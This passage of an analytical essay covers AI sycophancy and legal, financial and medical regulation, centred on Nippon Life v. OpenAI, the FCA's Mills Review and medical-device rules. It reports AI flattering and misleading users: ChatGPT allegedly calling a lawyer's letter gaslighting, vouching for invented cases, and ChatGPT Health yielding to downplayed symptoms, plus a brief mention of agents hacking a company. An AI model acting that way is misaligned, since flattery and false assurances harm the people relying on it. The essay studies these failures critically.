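| 2.1: independent judgement and candid advice | Act with independence and in the client's best interests | The lawyer gives the builder the tool's 70% as her own view |
| 1.1: competence | Provide a competent service | She misses the written-approval clause because the tool's memo leaves it out |
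| 1.4: communication | Give clients what they need to make informed decisions | The builder rejects the offer without learning how much his email hurts him |
| 5.1 and 5.3: supervision | Supervise work effectively and remain accountable for it | A partner checks the memo against the builder's story but not against the contract |
| 3.1: meritorious claims | Make only properly arguable submissions | She adds a fraud claim that has no basis in fact, because the tool shares the builder's anger |
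| 3.3: honesty to the court | Do not mislead the court, and draw its attention to relevant law | She tells the court that the parties had agreed a price, although she has read the email |

The supervision problem is the one that the unpaid-bonus memo in DLawBench illustrated, since that memo matched the client interview perfectly.

The two duties owed mainly to the court are harder to breach by accident. Rule 3.1 bans frivolous claims, and a claim with a 30% chance of success isn't frivolous. Much of Rule 3.3 depends on what the lawyer knows. If the tool never shows her a binding decision against the builder, she can't knowingly hide it, so her failure is probably one of competence. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure partly closes this gap by requiring a reasonable inquiry before anyone signs a court filing.

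*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known US case on invented citations, also involved one-sided questions, though people usually describe it as a case of AI hallucination (inventing facts). A lawyer asked ChatGPT to argue that a time limit had stopped running against his client, then repeatedly asked for supporting cases, but never asked whether the argument was any good. ChatGPT made up some of the cases and, when he asked whether they were real, replied that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

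In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a client did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The High Court found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research instead of the other way round, and referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Clients now bring their lawyers AI-written analyses of their own cases, and a solicitor who adopts one also adopts any flattery in it.

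### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association issued its first ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, communication, honesty to courts and supervision among its main themes. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task, and they may not leave it work that calls for their own professional judgement.

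Under the opinion's guidance on communication, a lawyer should tell the client about the use of AI if its output will influence a significant decision. The opinion gives the example of using AI to evaluate how a lawsuit might end. The builder's lawyer should therefore have told him where the 70% estimate came from. That might have made him more cautious, though people don't always care about the source of an estimate they like.

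The opinion's warnings about accuracy mostly concern false or invented output. The builder's lawyer could confirm that every citation in the memo is genuine and still give him bad advice because of what the memo leaves out. A better check would be to give the tool the contract and the email without saying which side she represents, and compare its answer with the memo.

Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that in August 2026 a New York City Bar Association committee proposed that the model rules themselves deal with AI, after concluding that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Rule 2.1 already implies this, but new wording could still help if it required lawyers to test an AI's assessment from the other side's point of view. Few lawyers would think to do that after reading a warning about fake cases.

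### Why advocates may be one-sided

Lawyers take their clients' side for a living, but an AI that does the same can still be open to objection, because the value of one-sided argument depends on who hears it. Such argument is useful in court because the homeowner's lawyer will answer the builder's claims and a neutral judge will decide between them. But when the builder meets privately with his lawyer, nobody speaks for the homeowner unless that lawyer does.

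An AI isn't being sycophantic when it writes a forceful brief for the builder at the lawyer's request, because a partisan argument is a legitimate objective. But it fails her if she asks for the builder's odds of winning and it repeats the brief's conclusions with a percentage attached.

The two tasks are easy to mix up because a lawyer may do both in the same conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so an hour spent drafting the builder's arguments could plausibly skew its estimate of his chances. It would be safer to ask for the assessment first, or in a new conversation. Asking the chatbot to argue the homeowner's case is also a good idea, but two persuasive arguments don't show how likely the builder is to win, so the lawyer still has to weigh them.

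A lawyer who tells someone she has no case must still do the research needed to support that opinion. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a Minnesota lawyer told a woman that she had no case without doing that research or warning her about the deadline for suing. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict against his firm. An AI trained to discourage every claim would also be rejecting claims without the research to justify it.

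### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The leading US case on chatbots and unauthorised practice began with a letter from a lawyer who gave his client unwelcome advice. Nippon Life (2026), a US insurer with a Japanese parent, describes the events in the complaint it filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March 2026, so most of what follows is one side's account.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Some reports wrongly describe her as a former employee of the insurer. Nippon stopped her benefits in 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means she could not bring it again.

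A year later she wrote to her lawyer, saying that the settlement might have resulted from errors or missing documents and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied four days later that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened.

According to Nippon, Dela Torre uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer was "gaslighting" her, which means manipulating her into doubting her own judgement. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

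She filed a motion to reopen the case on 22 January 2025, two days before the one-year limit for a motion on those grounds. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted it. She argued in it, among other things, that her own former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The part of the rule she relied on covers misconduct by an opposing party, so it didn't fit that complaint well. A candid adviser would have told her about both the deadline and the poor fit.

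On 13 February 2025, the court refused to reopen the case. It found the settlement valid and enforceable, and added that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 30 further filings in the old case and 57 in the new one. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them, based partly on their style and icons, which resemble ChatGPT's. One filing cited a case that, according to Nippon, does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it produced a summary.

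The court's findings cover the settlement and Dela Torre's reasons for reopening the case. No court has found that ChatGPT called the letter gaslighting, that it caused her to fire her lawyers, or that OpenAI designed it to encourage her. Nippon paraphrases the conversation without reproducing it, so it isn't clear what else she told the chatbot. Her question also invited a particular answer, and the complaint can't show what ChatGPT would have said if she had asked only what the letter meant.

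### The three claims and OpenAI's answer

Nippon makes three claims under Illinois law:

- **Tortious interference with a contract.** OpenAI intentionally induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped her to use court procedures for an improper purpose, which Nippon says was revenge.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

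The plaintiff is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke the law, and orders to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practising law in Illinois.

Flattery matters most to the interference claim. Under the legal commentary that Nippon cites, inducement can be persuasion that exerts only moral pressure, and a chatbot that tells a doubtful user she is right could qualify. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that it could collect training data, which would be a motive. But Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the user's settlement contract and intended her to break it, and a general wish to keep users engaged is very different from that intention.

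OpenAI first responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot isn't a person and doesn't draw on "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments.

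Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a law library also widens access to justice without understanding the law. Unlike a library, though, ChatGPT can read a woman's letter from her lawyer and give her a sycophantic opinion on it.

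In its reply, Nippon argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that the company's intent showed in how it trained the model, and that its monitoring systems made it aware of the chats. Nippon also cited OpenAI's own report on AI agents that hacked into another company, where OpenAI described the agents as pursuing a goal to extreme lengths. OpenAI answers that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome.

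The case was still pending in October 2026, and the court has yet to decide whether ChatGPT, or OpenAI through it, practised law.

### An odd choice of statute

Nippon relied on the Illinois General Assembly's *Attorney Act*, which bars any "person" from practising law without a licence. A 1917 statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 220/1*, makes it unlawful for a corporation to provide legal services or advice. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company accused of advising customers through a chatbot.

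Nippon's complaint doesn't explain why it chose the Attorney Act over the 1917 law. The 1917 law exempts non-profit corporations, under the Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 220/5*, and one of the two defendants is OpenAI's non-profit parent. But the other is a for-profit company, so the exemption can't fully explain the choice. Nippon may have preferred the Attorney Act because it expressly allows a court to award actual damages. The Act's civil penalty is capped at $5,000 and goes to a legal-aid foundation, so Nippon's demand for $10 million must depend largely on its other claims.

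The choice also gives OpenAI's "not a person" argument too much prominence, because Nippon is suing two companies and statutes often treat a company as a person. It is harder to say whether a company practises law when its software answers a question that no employee has read.

An insurer is an unusual party to bring such a claim. According to Illinois Courts, the state's lawyer regulator investigates unlicensed people and takes them to court, as it did seven times in 2016. These laws exist mainly to protect the public from incompetent advice. Dela Torre received the advice but isn't a party to the case, and the insurer seeking damages is her opponent.

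### From explanation to lawsuit in four stages

In *Designed to Agree*, published in September 2026, Stanford Law School's Eran Kahana uses the case to explain how flattery can turn an explanation into a lawsuit. He divides the conversation into four stages, illustrated here with invented answers to someone in Dela Torre's position:

1. The AI tailors an explanation to the facts. ("A signed release usually ends the claims it covers.")
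2. The AI applies the law to the user's case. ("Your release covers this claim.")
3. The AI changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants. ("You were pressured, so the release probably won't stand.")
4. The AI recommends action or produces a legal document. ("Here is your motion to reopen the case.")

Kahana argues that an AI can give a tailored explanation of the law without a licence, but cannot apply the law to the user's own case. He places sycophancy at the third stage and thinks it leads from a legal opinion to a court filing.

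If Nippon's allegations are true, this is a believable account of what happened to Dela Torre, but it is less convincing about what the law prohibits. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include preparing court papers and, in general, all advice to clients on legal matters. Kahana accepts that drafting Dela Torre's motion would have been unauthorised practice under that definition with or without the flattery.

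Flattery is neither necessary nor sufficient for unauthorised practice. Suppose a second chatbot had told her that her lawyer was right and the motion would almost certainly fail, but drafted it because she insisted. It would have been honest, but it would still have prepared a court paper, as the flattering one did. If a third had said only that she deserved better and should trust her instincts, it would have been sycophantic, but it is hard to call that legal advice.

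The gaslighting answer, the most flattering thing ChatGPT allegedly said, may not count as legal advice. Kahana treats it as a conclusion about a legal relationship. But as Nippon describes it, ChatGPT judged the letter's tone and motives, and a brusque letter can still be legally correct.

The rule also prohibits good answers. On Kahana's analysis, a chatbot that told her "Your release covers this claim" would break the rule, because that sentence applies the law to her case. Yet it was the most useful thing anyone could tell her. Her lawyer had told her the same thing, and the court later upheld the release.

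In March, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Kahana called for fixed refusals that users could not override whenever a system was about to give a tailored legal conclusion. He still supports such refusals, but now thinks that refusing as soon as an answer touches on the user's own case is too early, because it would also block harmless explanations that people without lawyers need.

He proposes two safeguards instead. When the AI is about to recommend a course of action or draft something for filing, it should slow down, ask for missing facts, separate the user's assertions from the record, and present the counterarguments. If the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or an existing lawyer, it should stop and direct them to a licensed lawyer.

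The slower conversation would have helped Dela Torre, who needed to hear the counterarguments. Kahana says that none of these steps counts as practising law in Illinois, but that isn't certain. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* cites a committee's earlier view that merely advising a lay person on how to complete and file corporate forms was unauthorised practice. If that is right, explaining the weaknesses in someone's planned motion could also be unauthorised practice. Directing her to a lawyer might have achieved little, since she had just rejected one lawyer's advice.

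The four stages also oversimplify the process, because sycophancy can begin with the first explanation. An AI that infers what a user hopes for could accurately explain how courts set aside unfair settlements but omit how rarely they do so, without applying the law to her case. Kahana's proposed test for preference sensitivity could catch this, because it compares the authorities the AI cites as well as its conclusions.

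In his March post, Kahana was doubtful about bringing unauthorised-practice claims against developers. He thought the other two claims were more promising because they don't require a court to decide whether an AI can practise law, and he preferred to treat the case as a product liability case.

### England, Wales and the EU

Most of this argument would not arise in England and Wales. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities for authorised people, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and some property and probate work, but giving legal advice is not on it. So anyone may tell a neighbour that a release is invalid, and a company may do so through a chatbot. Drafting a document for a user to file is probably also allowed, although the limits of "conducting litigation" are disputed.

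EU countries set their own rules on legal services, and Germany's are comparatively strict. But in 2021 its Federal Court of Justice allowed a publisher to offer software that built contracts from a user's answers to set questions. The court reasoned that the software worked from standard situations and did not examine an individual's case. The provider of a chatbot that reads and responds to a person's letter would find that defence harder to use.

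The English approach avoids banning honest answers, but it does little to protect people from dishonest ones. In June 2026 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, published two studies of this lack of protection. The first, summarised in its *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, found almost no standards written specifically for AI legal tools that consumers use directly. Of the standards that might apply, 58% were non-binding guidance with no means of enforcement. Protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable users, directing people to specialist help, and providing a way to complain and obtain compensation.

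For the second study, researchers surveyed 1,000 adults. Most were optimistic: 70% expected AI to make legal services easier to use and 64% expected them to become more affordable. They also identified five protections that they were unwilling to give up:

- a minimum guarantee of accuracy;
- no important action without their informed consent;
- human oversight at all times;
- compensation or another remedy for harm;
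- safety, including protection of personal information.

None of the five deals directly with flattery. An accuracy guarantee would help if an AI misstated the law, but not if it presented only the law the user wanted to hear. Consent would not have protected Dela Torre either, because she apparently wanted all of those motions.

### Access to justice

The best argument against strict rules is that many people have no lawyer. About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help, according to the Legal Services Board. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) notes that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in US federal appeals courts in 2025. For them the alternative to a chatbot may be a printed form, a relative's opinion or giving up. Even a somewhat sycophantic chatbot could leave a tenant better off if it explains that a landlord must return a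 deposit.

Dela Torre's case is a poor example of that need. Stanford Law School's March post describes her as reaching for the only legal resource she could access, but by Nippon's account she had a lawyer who answered her within four days. She may have lacked an independent second opinion, because her complaint was partly about him. A chatbot could provide one cheaply, and a good chatbot would have told her that her lawyer was right.

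Sycophancy is most dangerous in this kind of second opinion. A person with no lawyer who gets an over-optimistic answer gains some information along with false hope, but someone who drops correct advice because a chatbot supports their own view ends up worse off than before. Joe Riley's refusal of cancer treatment followed a similar course.

Consulting a chatbot about a lawyer's letter can also weaken the confidentiality of legal advice. On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant could not keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors, partly because he had not used it on his lawyers' instructions. On the same day, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself. A client who secretly asks a chatbot to check their lawyer's advice looks more like the New York defendant.

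The costs also fall on others, including Nippon, which puts its own at about $300,000. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI-written text in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. These filings may well include good claims that people couldn't previously afford to bring, so the rise isn't simply a measure of harm.

Courts have mostly responded by penalising or warning the user. Pierga describes a $10,000 penalty in Missouri and a $2,900 one in Michigan for filings with invented cases. In January 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to punish a man whose filings seemed to contain invented cases, but it reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter". Formal Opinion 512 interprets the duties of lawyers, so it doesn't apply to these litigants, but they must still follow the courts' own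 rules. Penalties may lead users to check citations, but are unlikely to help them recognise that a chatbot has exaggerated their chances, because users have no neutral estimate to compare with the chatbot's.

A federal court in northern New York has its own virtual assistant that guides people through its procedures, and Alaska's courts have worked with a technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers. A court has no commercial reason to keep users talking, though its chatbot could still inherit sycophancy from the underlying model. These tools also tend to explain procedure, while Dela Torre needed somebody to assess her case.

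Regulators can also bring the AI inside the profession, as England has done. The SRA approved an AI-based law firm in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that the firm has since won a case. A client who received a flattering assessment from such a firm could complain about it as they could about any other solicitor's advice, and the firm could not defend itself by saying its software was only a tool. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have little reason to seek the same status, because their chatbots can give legal advice in England without it.

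## Do financial and medical rules reach a general-purpose chatbot?

Financial and medical rules mostly don't reach general-purpose chatbots, at least as regulators now read them. A developer's best argument that financial rules don't apply to it is that it isn't in the business of advising on investments. Medical-device rules depend on what the maker says its product is for, so a developer can usually avoid them by not claiming that its chatbot diagnoses or treats anyone. Flattery can therefore turn an answer into investment advice much more easily than it can turn a chatbot into a medical device.

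### When an answer becomes financial advice

The 62-year-old with the £180,000 pension could have asked ChatGPT about her favourite share instead of going to a regulated firm. In the UK, a company needs FCA authorisation to advise investors, by way of business, on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. "This share is a good buy" could count as such advice, but "Shares have usually beaten cash over 20 years" does not, because it names no particular investment.

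Most firms that already have FCA authorisation face a narrower test. Since 2018, their advice has counted as regulated only if it is a personal recommendation, which has three features:

- It goes to a particular person and not just to the public at large.
- It recommends a step, such as buying, selling or keeping a particular investment.
- It presents that step as suitable for the person, or takes their circumstances into account.

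In the UK, a developer without authorisation can't rely on the narrower test. Its chatbot could meet the wider definition by praising a share to someone it has no information about, so it is a weak defence to say that the chatbot's answers aren't really personal.

The developer has a stronger argument under the phrase "by way of business", which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. OpenAI runs a business, but people also use ChatGPT for recipes, homework and code, so it is debatable whether OpenAI is in the business of advising on investments. That argument weakens as developers add financial features. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that users, initially in the United States, could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT.

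Guidance, such as explaining how pensions work or narrowing a list of options, is help that stops short of regulated advice. Anyone may give it. Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support, which sits between guidance and full advice. For example, a pension provider might suggest a diversified fund to all customers who are close to retirement and hold most of their savings in one share, without assessing each customer's full circumstances.

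A general-purpose chatbot can be far more personal than that, because it responds to what users tell it about their age, debts and hopes. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they are not allowed to offer similar help, while AI companies with no authorisation can influence the same customers. The firms have a commercial reason to complain, since only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, but they are right that the rules treat them differently.

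EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation, so a developer can more easily argue there than in the UK that its chatbot gives only general information.

The US definition is broader in some ways. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The advice doesn't have to be personal. The SEC reads "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, and its staff have long held that giving advice about specific securities more than rarely can count as being in the business. On paper, a paid chatbot that discusses shares every day could meet all of these conditions.

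The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary. A chatbot that replies to a user about her own pension looks much less like a newsletter. If the SEC treated the chatbot's developer as an investment adviser, the developer would owe her a fiduciary duty.

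### What the Mills Review found

The FCA Board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His review, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and a survey of 5,026 UK adults.

About 26% of adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Mills estimates that 9 million people ask such tools financial questions. People seem to use AI most where a mistake could be expensive. Of those who had shopped for investments in the past year, 34% used AI, compared with 8% of those shopping for home insurance. Of those who had looked for debt advice, 45% used AI, but the survey included only about 100 such people.

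In a survey that described someone getting advice about investment options from a general-purpose tool, only 40% of respondents knew that there was no formal route to redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A customer who received flattering advice from a regulated firm could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who received it from ChatGPT could not.

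Mills's chapter on consumers concentrates on over-reliance and steering, and does not mention sycophancy. Steering is when a company uses an AI to push customers towards choices that suit the company. Mills warns that an interface may seem neutral even though its owner has optimised it for "engagement, conversion or revenue". An AI could learn which prompts work best on each customer and adapt them during the conversation.

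Steering and sycophancy overlap in engagement, since people may return to a chatbot that agrees with them. Otherwise, steering moves customers away from what they would have chosen, while sycophancy encourages what they already want. An auditor looking for steering might compare a chatbot's suggestions with the commissions its owner earns, but would find nothing wrong in the pension case, because the developer gains nothing from her choice of share.

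Over-reliance is closer to the problem, but it describes the user's behaviour rather than the chatbot's. Mills puts 7% of adults in a group that has little confidence in using AI but trusts its answers too much, and another 19% in a confident group that also tends to be uncritical. Both groups could probably learn to question an AI more, but that is harder when the AI agrees with them, because people have little reason to question an answer they already believe.

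In an early example of the consequences, debt advisers told Mills that some clients had first asked a general-purpose chatbot and received incorrect information, which the advisers then had to talk them out of. Mills connects this with research showing that misinformation can keep affecting people's decisions after it is corrected. Joe Riley's doctors had the same difficulty correcting misinformation.

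### The proposed review of the perimeter

Mills judged the existing framework sound, including its focus on activities. The FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out. But he found that general-purpose AI can influence financial decisions without clearly carrying out any regulated activity. Referral fees and paid placement could make the boundary of regulation harder to draw, because a developer that earns money from users' financial choices looks more like a financial business.

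His first recommendation is that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, between early October 2026 and 6 January 2027. The review would look at how people use the tools, what harm could result, and how three legal tests apply to conversations with an AI: the line between advice and guidance, the business requirement, and the rules on promoting and arranging investments. The FCA could then change its guidance, leave things as they are, or recommend a wider perimeter to the government, since the Treasury decides where the perimeter lies.

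Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can also bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to obtain full authorisation. This could suit chatbots fairly well. For instance, the FCA might require an assistant that discusses investments to keep its risk warnings when a user objects, without treating the developer as a financial adviser for every other purpose.

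### The FCA's position and its critics

The FCA says that general-purpose AI falls outside its remit. In notes to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, it explains that these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the remit.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), of FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the FCA's conclusion that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. He tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He accepts that there are "genuine legal complications", but thinks the conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny".

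He has a point, because the FCA's explanation relies on what the tool is for, while the legal definition of advice depends on what the adviser says. A tool's purpose is relevant to the separate question of whether its developer is in the business of advising. Investment advice is also harder to call incidental when millions of people ask for it and the developer knows this. But if every developer needed authorisation as soon as its chatbot discussed a share, many would block such questions, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose the useful answers as well as the flattering ones.

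The FCA has acknowledged several times this year that the limits of its remit are under pressure, but it has not changed them. Its March perimeter report set out where it thinks the strain lies (Sheldon, 2026, *FCA's AI Approach Makes Finance Advisers' Calls Harder*). In September it was still considering whether to review the perimeter (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*).

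Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller answer in a speech on 19 October. She accepted that the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice was blurring. But Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes her as saying that "our answer is not simply to expand our remit", and that the FCA wanted to make the existing boundary clear. She asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. She also said the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work.

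Disclaimers would correct some misunderstandings. In the FCA's July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. According to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*, 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice lost them money. They could learn otherwise from a disclaimer saying "you will not get compensation".

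They would learn much less from a warning that AI makes mistakes, since 73% already knew that. Such a warning would do even less about flattery, since the explicit labels that Ibrahim and co-authors tested didn't make a sycophantic AI less influential. A disclaimer might also help developers more than users, because developers could use it as evidence that they never meant to offer advice.

Three days after Rusu's speech, in the interview that Professional Adviser published, Sara Woodroffe ruled out pressing for new legislation. The FCA next issued a statement on agentic AI in November, warning that firms must communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*). It has not announced any decision to widen the perimeter, so for now the pension client has more protection if she asks her broker's chatbot than if she asks ChatGPT the same question.

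### When software becomes a medical device

If the 58-year-old man with a lump in his neck had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead of the hospital's assistant, the main question in the UK, the EU and the United States would be whether the chatbot is a medical device. That depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker intends.

| | When software is a medical device | What usually keeps a general-purpose chatbot out |
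|---|---|---|
| UK | The maker's labels, instructions or promotional material give it a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease | The developer makes no medical claims |
| EU | The test is similar, and also takes account of sales statements and the maker's clinical evaluation | The preamble to the EU regulation excludes software for general purposes, even in a healthcare setting |
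| United States | The company intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and regulators can infer that intention from its claims, its design and how it reaches users | The developer presents it as a source of general information |

The MHRA applied the British test to language models in a 2023 post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. It considered a general-purpose model unlikely to qualify as a medical device if its developer did not claim it could be used for a medical purpose. A model that a developer had adapted for or directed towards medical uses probably would qualify.

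If a chatbot qualifies as a medical device, its maker must produce evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed. In the EU, an outside body must normally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale. That assessment would be a natural time to check whether the chatbot gives in to anxious patients, but the assessor would have to think of testing for it.

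Rules that define a medical device by its intended purpose, rather than its actual use, rightly exclude a search engine that people use to look up their symptoms. But they also let a developer treat its chatbot as general-purpose while knowing that millions of people ask it about lumps, chest pain and medication.

A "wellbeing" label can also keep software outside medical device rules. EU law excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing purposes. In the United States, Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a lenient approach to other low-risk wellness products. Two companies could use the same model, one in an app that "helps you feel calmer" and the other in an app that "treats anxiety disorder". The second would need to satisfy the FDA, but the first might not,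 even though a user having a panic attack could type the same words into either.

Under MHRA guidance, a maker can't avoid medical device rules by adding "this is not a medical device" if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. A wellbeing app that advertises lower depression scores has probably made such a claim. The FDA also expects general wellness products to be low-risk, and a chatbot that talks to suicidal users would probably not meet that condition.

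The rules may even discourage useful disclosure. A developer that measured how often its chatbot falsely reassured cancer patients, lowered that rate and advertised the change would move closer to making a medical claim, and so would face more regulatory risk than a competitor that said nothing about cancer.

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said the product would support medical care without replacing it and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It was not initially available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Anthropic introduced a similar feature that lets some US subscribers connect their health records to Claude.

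A product like this is harder to describe as general-purpose. A chatbot that reads a man's scan report and explains what it means for him is doing part of a doctor's job, whatever its terms of use say. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it serves health professionals who can check its reasoning, so a product for patients can't use that exemption. OpenAI's stronger argument is that explaining a result differs from diagnosing a disease. That argument works when the chatbot explains that a word in the report means a swelling, but it is much weaker when the chatbot tells him "this is almost certainly nothing".

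In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 medical scenarios under 16 conditions and compared its advice with doctors' judgements. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, adding a remark from a friend or relative who played down the symptoms often changed the advice, usually towards less urgent care. This isn't quite sycophancy as defined here, because the remark didn't come from the patient, but a patient who hopes to stay at home could have a similar effect by playing down their own symptoms.

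### Laws against posing as a professional

US states have begun to fill part of this gap with laws about who may claim to be a doctor or therapist. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply an AI holds a healthcare licence or that its advice comes from a licensed person. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it.

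Nevada and Illinois passed stricter laws on mental health in 2025. Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois prohibits anyone who is not a licensed professional from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

The Illinois law also restricts licensed therapists, who may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Such communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. A therapist therefore can't hand an anxious client over to a chatbot for reassurance, even if its advice is good.

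The same client can still use ChatGPT at home. The Illinois law allows self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and developers of general-purpose chatbots can argue that their products offer conversation, not treatment. It isn't clear whether that argument holds when a user describes depression and the chatbot responds with a week of exercises.

A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields including medicine and law, whether or not the chatbot uses a professional title. The owner would be liable even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. The bill would apply to general-purpose chatbots much more directly than California's law does. It would also have the same weakness as the unauthorised-practice rules that Nippon Life is using against OpenAI, because correct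 advice could violate it as easily as flattering advice.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has taken a different approach by letting AI systems do a small part of a doctor's job under agreed limits. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company in return for safeguards. In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could act alone.

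A second pilot goes further by allowing new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing for acne on 5 October without requiring a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

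These limits also restrict what flattery can do, though Utah may not have chosen them for that reason. Unlike the models that gave in to simulated emergency patients, Nolla's AI can't prescribe an opioid under pressure, because none are on its list. Leaving opioids off the list is more dependable than telling a model to be firm, since it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour.

The AI could still give in on smaller matters. A patient who wants a stronger cream might insist that an earlier skin reaction was nothing, and the AI might accept that. The weekly checks would often miss this. As an invented example, if 2% of prescriptions were wrong for this reason and a doctor checked 20 at random each week, the sample would contain no such case about two weeks out of three. Doctors should therefore probably pick out conversations in which the patient argued with the AI instead of sampling at random.

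Utah can relax its own licensing rules but not federal device law, so a pilot there leaves open whether the FDA could regulate the same software. The pilot also doesn't help the man with the lump, because permission to prescribe acne cream has little bearing on a general-purpose chatbot.
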